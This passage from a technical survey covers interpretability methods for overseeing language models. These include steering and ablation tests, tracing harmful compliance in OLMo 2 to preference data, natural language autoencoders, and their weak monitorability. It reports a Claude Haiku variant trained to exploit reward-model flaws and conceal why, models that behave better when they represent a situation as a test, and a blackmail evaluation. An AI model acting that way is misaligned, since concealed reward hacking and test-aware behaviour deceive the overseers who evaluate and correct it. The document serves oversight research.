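Adding a third coordinate to the four-state example shows the difference. This coordinate is 0 for every ordinary input, and the model answers "true" whenever the truth coordinate plus twice the third one is positive. The false statement about sport is then at (3,-1,0), so the sum is -1 and the model answers "false". Setting the third coordinate to 1 raises the sum to $-1+2=1$, and the answer flips to "true". The intervention succeeds even though the third coordinate has no effect on the model's answer to any ordinary input.

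Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally uses it. In this example, setting the third coordinate to zero changes nothing, while setting the truth coordinate to zero leaves the model unable to tell true statements from false ones. But if a model stores the same information in two places and can work from either, removing one copy may have no effect even though the model normally uses both. A successful push shows that a direction can affect behaviour, and a successful removal is evidence that it normally does. RISE's reflection vectors passed both tests, but they may have worked mainly through the opening words of each step.

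Both tests need controls. A random direction of the same length shows how much any change of that size would disturb the model, and unrelated behaviour shows whether the effect is specific. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked specificity when they found an entry linked to a hazardous topic and pushed Gemma-2-2B-it strongly in the opposite direction. The model became less likely to refuse a request on that topic, but it still followed harmless instructions and refused an unrelated illicit request, so the push hadn't broken the model or switched off all its refusals. However, they reported only one target request, and their push strength of 50 may have taken the states well outside their normal range.

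Researchers can avoid unnatural states by changing the training data and retraining the model. This tests where a behaviour came from, and Xiao and Aranguri checked their categories this way.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 378,341 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a response to prefer and a response to avoid. The researchers wanted to know what this training stage had changed without deciding in advance what to look for.

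They took real user prompts and collected one response from the model before this stage and one from the model after it. They ran both responses through the earlier model, averaged the hidden states over each response, and subtracted. The resulting vector $v_i$ represents how behaviour on prompt $i$ changed. For each preference pair $j$, they subtracted the average state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one to get a vector $u_j$. They then computed

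$$S_{ij}=\frac{v_i\cdot u_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

which is high when a pair would push the model in the direction in which it in fact changed. Clustering the rows and columns of this table puts prompts with similar changes next to each other, along with the training pairs that might have caused them.

Some groups concerned style. The later model used about six times as much bold text and wrote longer replies to greetings. Another group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier model refused and the later one carried out. In the matching training pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. An automated process had selected the preferred responses, and nobody had included these pairs on purpose.

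The later model complied in 7.6% of samples when a harmful request came with a harmless instruction about format, but almost never without one. The researchers had to read the group to find this behaviour, and then work out what triggered it. Ordinary safety tests can miss it because they usually leave such instructions out.

To find more of the responsible pairs, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts, used a language model to select 150 that triggered the behaviour, and ranked all the training pairs by their similarity to the average change on those prompts. This step relies on the language model's labels, so only the original discovery was label-free. The researchers then either removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, or reversed their preferences, and retrained the model. The table shows how often the retrained models complied.

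| How the researchers chose the 30,000 pairs | Pairs removed | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Estimated influence from gradients | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| A language model's rating of the text | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the pairs chosen from hidden states reduced the behaviour by 63%, and reversing them reduced it by 78%. This is good evidence that the pairs helped cause the behaviour, though the 78% should be compared with the 35% reduction from reversing 30,000 random pairs. Reversal also lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%.

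Choosing which pairs to remove by reading their text worked nearly as well as using the hidden states. A language model rated how harmful the two responses in each pair were, and removing pairs based on those ratings achieved a 53% reduction. The ratings did better than the hidden states when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Using the hidden states cost about \$30, compared with \$500 for the ratings. These comparisons cover only the ranking of pairs, so they don't show whether clustering the responses by their text would have revealed the problem.

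The researchers repeated the clustering on eight random samples of prompts and pairs and, by inspection, found the same kinds of groups. When they applied it to the newer OLMo 3, they found a group of harmful role-play requests. On those requests, the share of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before the preference stage to 70.0% after it.

### Describing hidden states in words

Reading examples and naming groups is slow, and a natural language autoencoder tries to skip it by turning each hidden state directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser $V$, receives a hidden state in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor $R$, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild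 the state. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h-R(z)\|^2,\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

where $z$ is the text. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the states.

Although nobody labels the states, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this preparation it writes nonsense. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. The training objective rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the state, whether or not they are true. The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

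The descriptions have still helped in practice. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the answer began, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

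**Interventions through text.** An overseer can edit the description of a hidden state, turn the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and add the difference to the model's hidden state. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. That could mean the description captured a plan, but the edit might also have directly made the word "mouse" more likely.

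A second experiment ruled out this explanation. A system prompt indicated that the model would earn a reward for even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd answers more often than it did after a random push of the same kind. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer to give, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice. But the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the model's public interface.

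**Signs that a model represents a situation as a test.** A model may behave better when it represents a situation as a test than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with transcripts from ordinary use. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They counted two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. In ten of the 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's own text never mentioned a test.

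The rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. But it isn't an estimate of how often the model recognises one. Each transcript had 50 descriptions, so a false alarm in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The descriptions also missed cases in a blackmail scenario, where the model often wrote openly that it might be in a test. They detected this less often than a reader of the transcript did.

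The verbaliser is a language model, so it might also draw its own conclusions. If a hidden state represents an exam-style chemistry question, the verbaliser could infer that the question comes from an evaluation even if the model being studied had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is smaller for a linear probe.

The most demanding test was to find a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A made-up academic paper in its training data described 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it established that the model represented its odd habits as known flaws in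 reward models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, which they hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setting. Their entries revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder didn't help when the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the made-up paper, because a simple search for "reward model" found the paper almost at once. It also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

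Several features of the audit made success easier. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the made-up paper. This advantage is legitimate, because an overseer could also start from a copy of a real model. The choice of layer is more of a problem, because the researchers used one where earlier work had located a feature for flaws in reward models. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and an overseer who didn't know the answer might have chosen that layer.

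A description is useful for oversight only if it helps a reader reject false accounts of what a model is doing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026 draft) argues that the training objective gives no reason to expect this, because the reconstructor has to rebuild one state from one text, and nothing penalises a text that would fit a false account equally well.

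He tested one published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using its reconstructor as the reader. He scored each candidate account $c$ of a state $h$ by the cosine similarity between $R(c)$ and $h$. In the first test, the wrong accounts described states from other conversations, and the right account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. In the second, another language model made each wrong account by changing a single claim in the right one, for example from trademark to copyright, while keeping at least 96% of the wording. The right account then scored higher only 60.2% of the time on average over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

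The reconstructor can identify which state a description belongs to and still do little better than guessing about a particular claim. The sample is small, and the second result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 47% to 73%. The test also treats the verbaliser's original description as true, although such descriptions often contain errors. If a third of the altered claims were already false and the reconstructor could only guess on those, its success rate on the rest would be about 65%, still far below its perfect score in the first test.

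A human reader would probably do worse than the reconstructor, since the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and the score also uses the real hidden state. Rewriting the descriptions in other words hardly changed the scores, so a private code between the two isn't the cause of the failure. Denamganaï suggests adding closely matched false accounts to the training objective, so that a description has to rule them out. This contrastive objective would need labels or some other way to establish that those accounts are false.

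### What internal access adds to a transcript

An overseer who can read everything a model wrote may not need its hidden states. Denamganaï gives a formal statement of when they could help. Let $\pi$ be one complete run of the model, $A(\pi)$ the set of all true statements about that run, and $X(\pi)$ whatever the overseer reads. If the overseer has read $x$, the statements it settles are those that hold in every run that would have produced the same reading:

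$$A_X(x)=\bigcap\{A(\pi'):X(\pi')=x\}$$

Adding hidden states to a transcript can therefore help only with questions the transcript leaves open. An overseer can read in the transcript whether the user asked about trademarks, but may need the hidden states to tell whether the model represented the conversation as a test.

Much of the evidence comes from questions that an overseer might be able to answer from the transcript alone. All of Denamganaï's false accounts contradict the conversation, so a reader of the transcript could in principle reject them, but he did not compare his method with such a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on the tasks they used to track training. Their results on when a model recognizes a test without saying so come closer to showing what hidden states could add, but nobody can check them directly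 against what the model represented. They point out that asking the model afterwards might also work, although it could then reason about clues it had missed earlier, or answer dishonestly.

The formal statement also assumes a reader with unlimited time. The answer to a question may be on page 400 of a transcript, and an overseer with thousands of transcripts won't read that far. Hidden states can then save effort even when they contain no information beyond the text, as in the search through OLMo 2's training data. The amount an overseer has to read is therefore a useful measure in itself.

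Hodoscope, a tool for reviewing the behaviour of AI agents, takes this approach. It groups the agents' actions instead of their hidden states, and the measure of success is how many items a reviewer reads before reaching the first real problem. If $m$ of $N$ items are real problems and the reviewer reads in random order, the expected number is

$$\frac{N+1}{m+1}$$

With four problems among 1,000 items, that is about 200.

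Grouping doesn't automatically improve on random order. Suppose a method divides the items into 20 groups of 50, all four problems fall into one group, and the reviewer takes one item from each group in turn. On average, the reviewer would check about 195 items to find the first problem, hardly fewer than in random order. If the four problems instead form a group of their own, the reviewer finds one within the first 20 items. Grouping therefore helps more when the method gives rare behaviour its own group, which k-means often fails to do. An overseer could also start with the groups that are more common in a new model than in an old one, which would help even if the groups were large.

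The measure has an advantage over silhouettes and agreement scores because it counts work an overseer has to do. It also applies equally to hidden states, actions and plain text, so it can be used to compare them directly. But it stops at the first problem, so a method could do well by finding one common fault quickly while leaving several rarer ones hidden. It also assumes that the reviewer will recognise a problem on sight. That is more likely with actions, which a reviewer can check against the task, than with a description of a hidden state, which may be partly invented.

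Grouping actions also works for models whose hidden states the overseer can't obtain, and it takes far less computation than a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state, so using it to cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. But actions can't reveal a motive that hasn't yet affected behaviour, and two agents may take the same action for different reasons.

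A fair test of internal access would give two reviewers the same transcripts and amount of time, but show the hidden states to only one of them. The audit of the model with the hidden motive came close, because the researchers ran the same agent with different sets of tools. But they measured whether the agent found the motive, not how much it had to read first.
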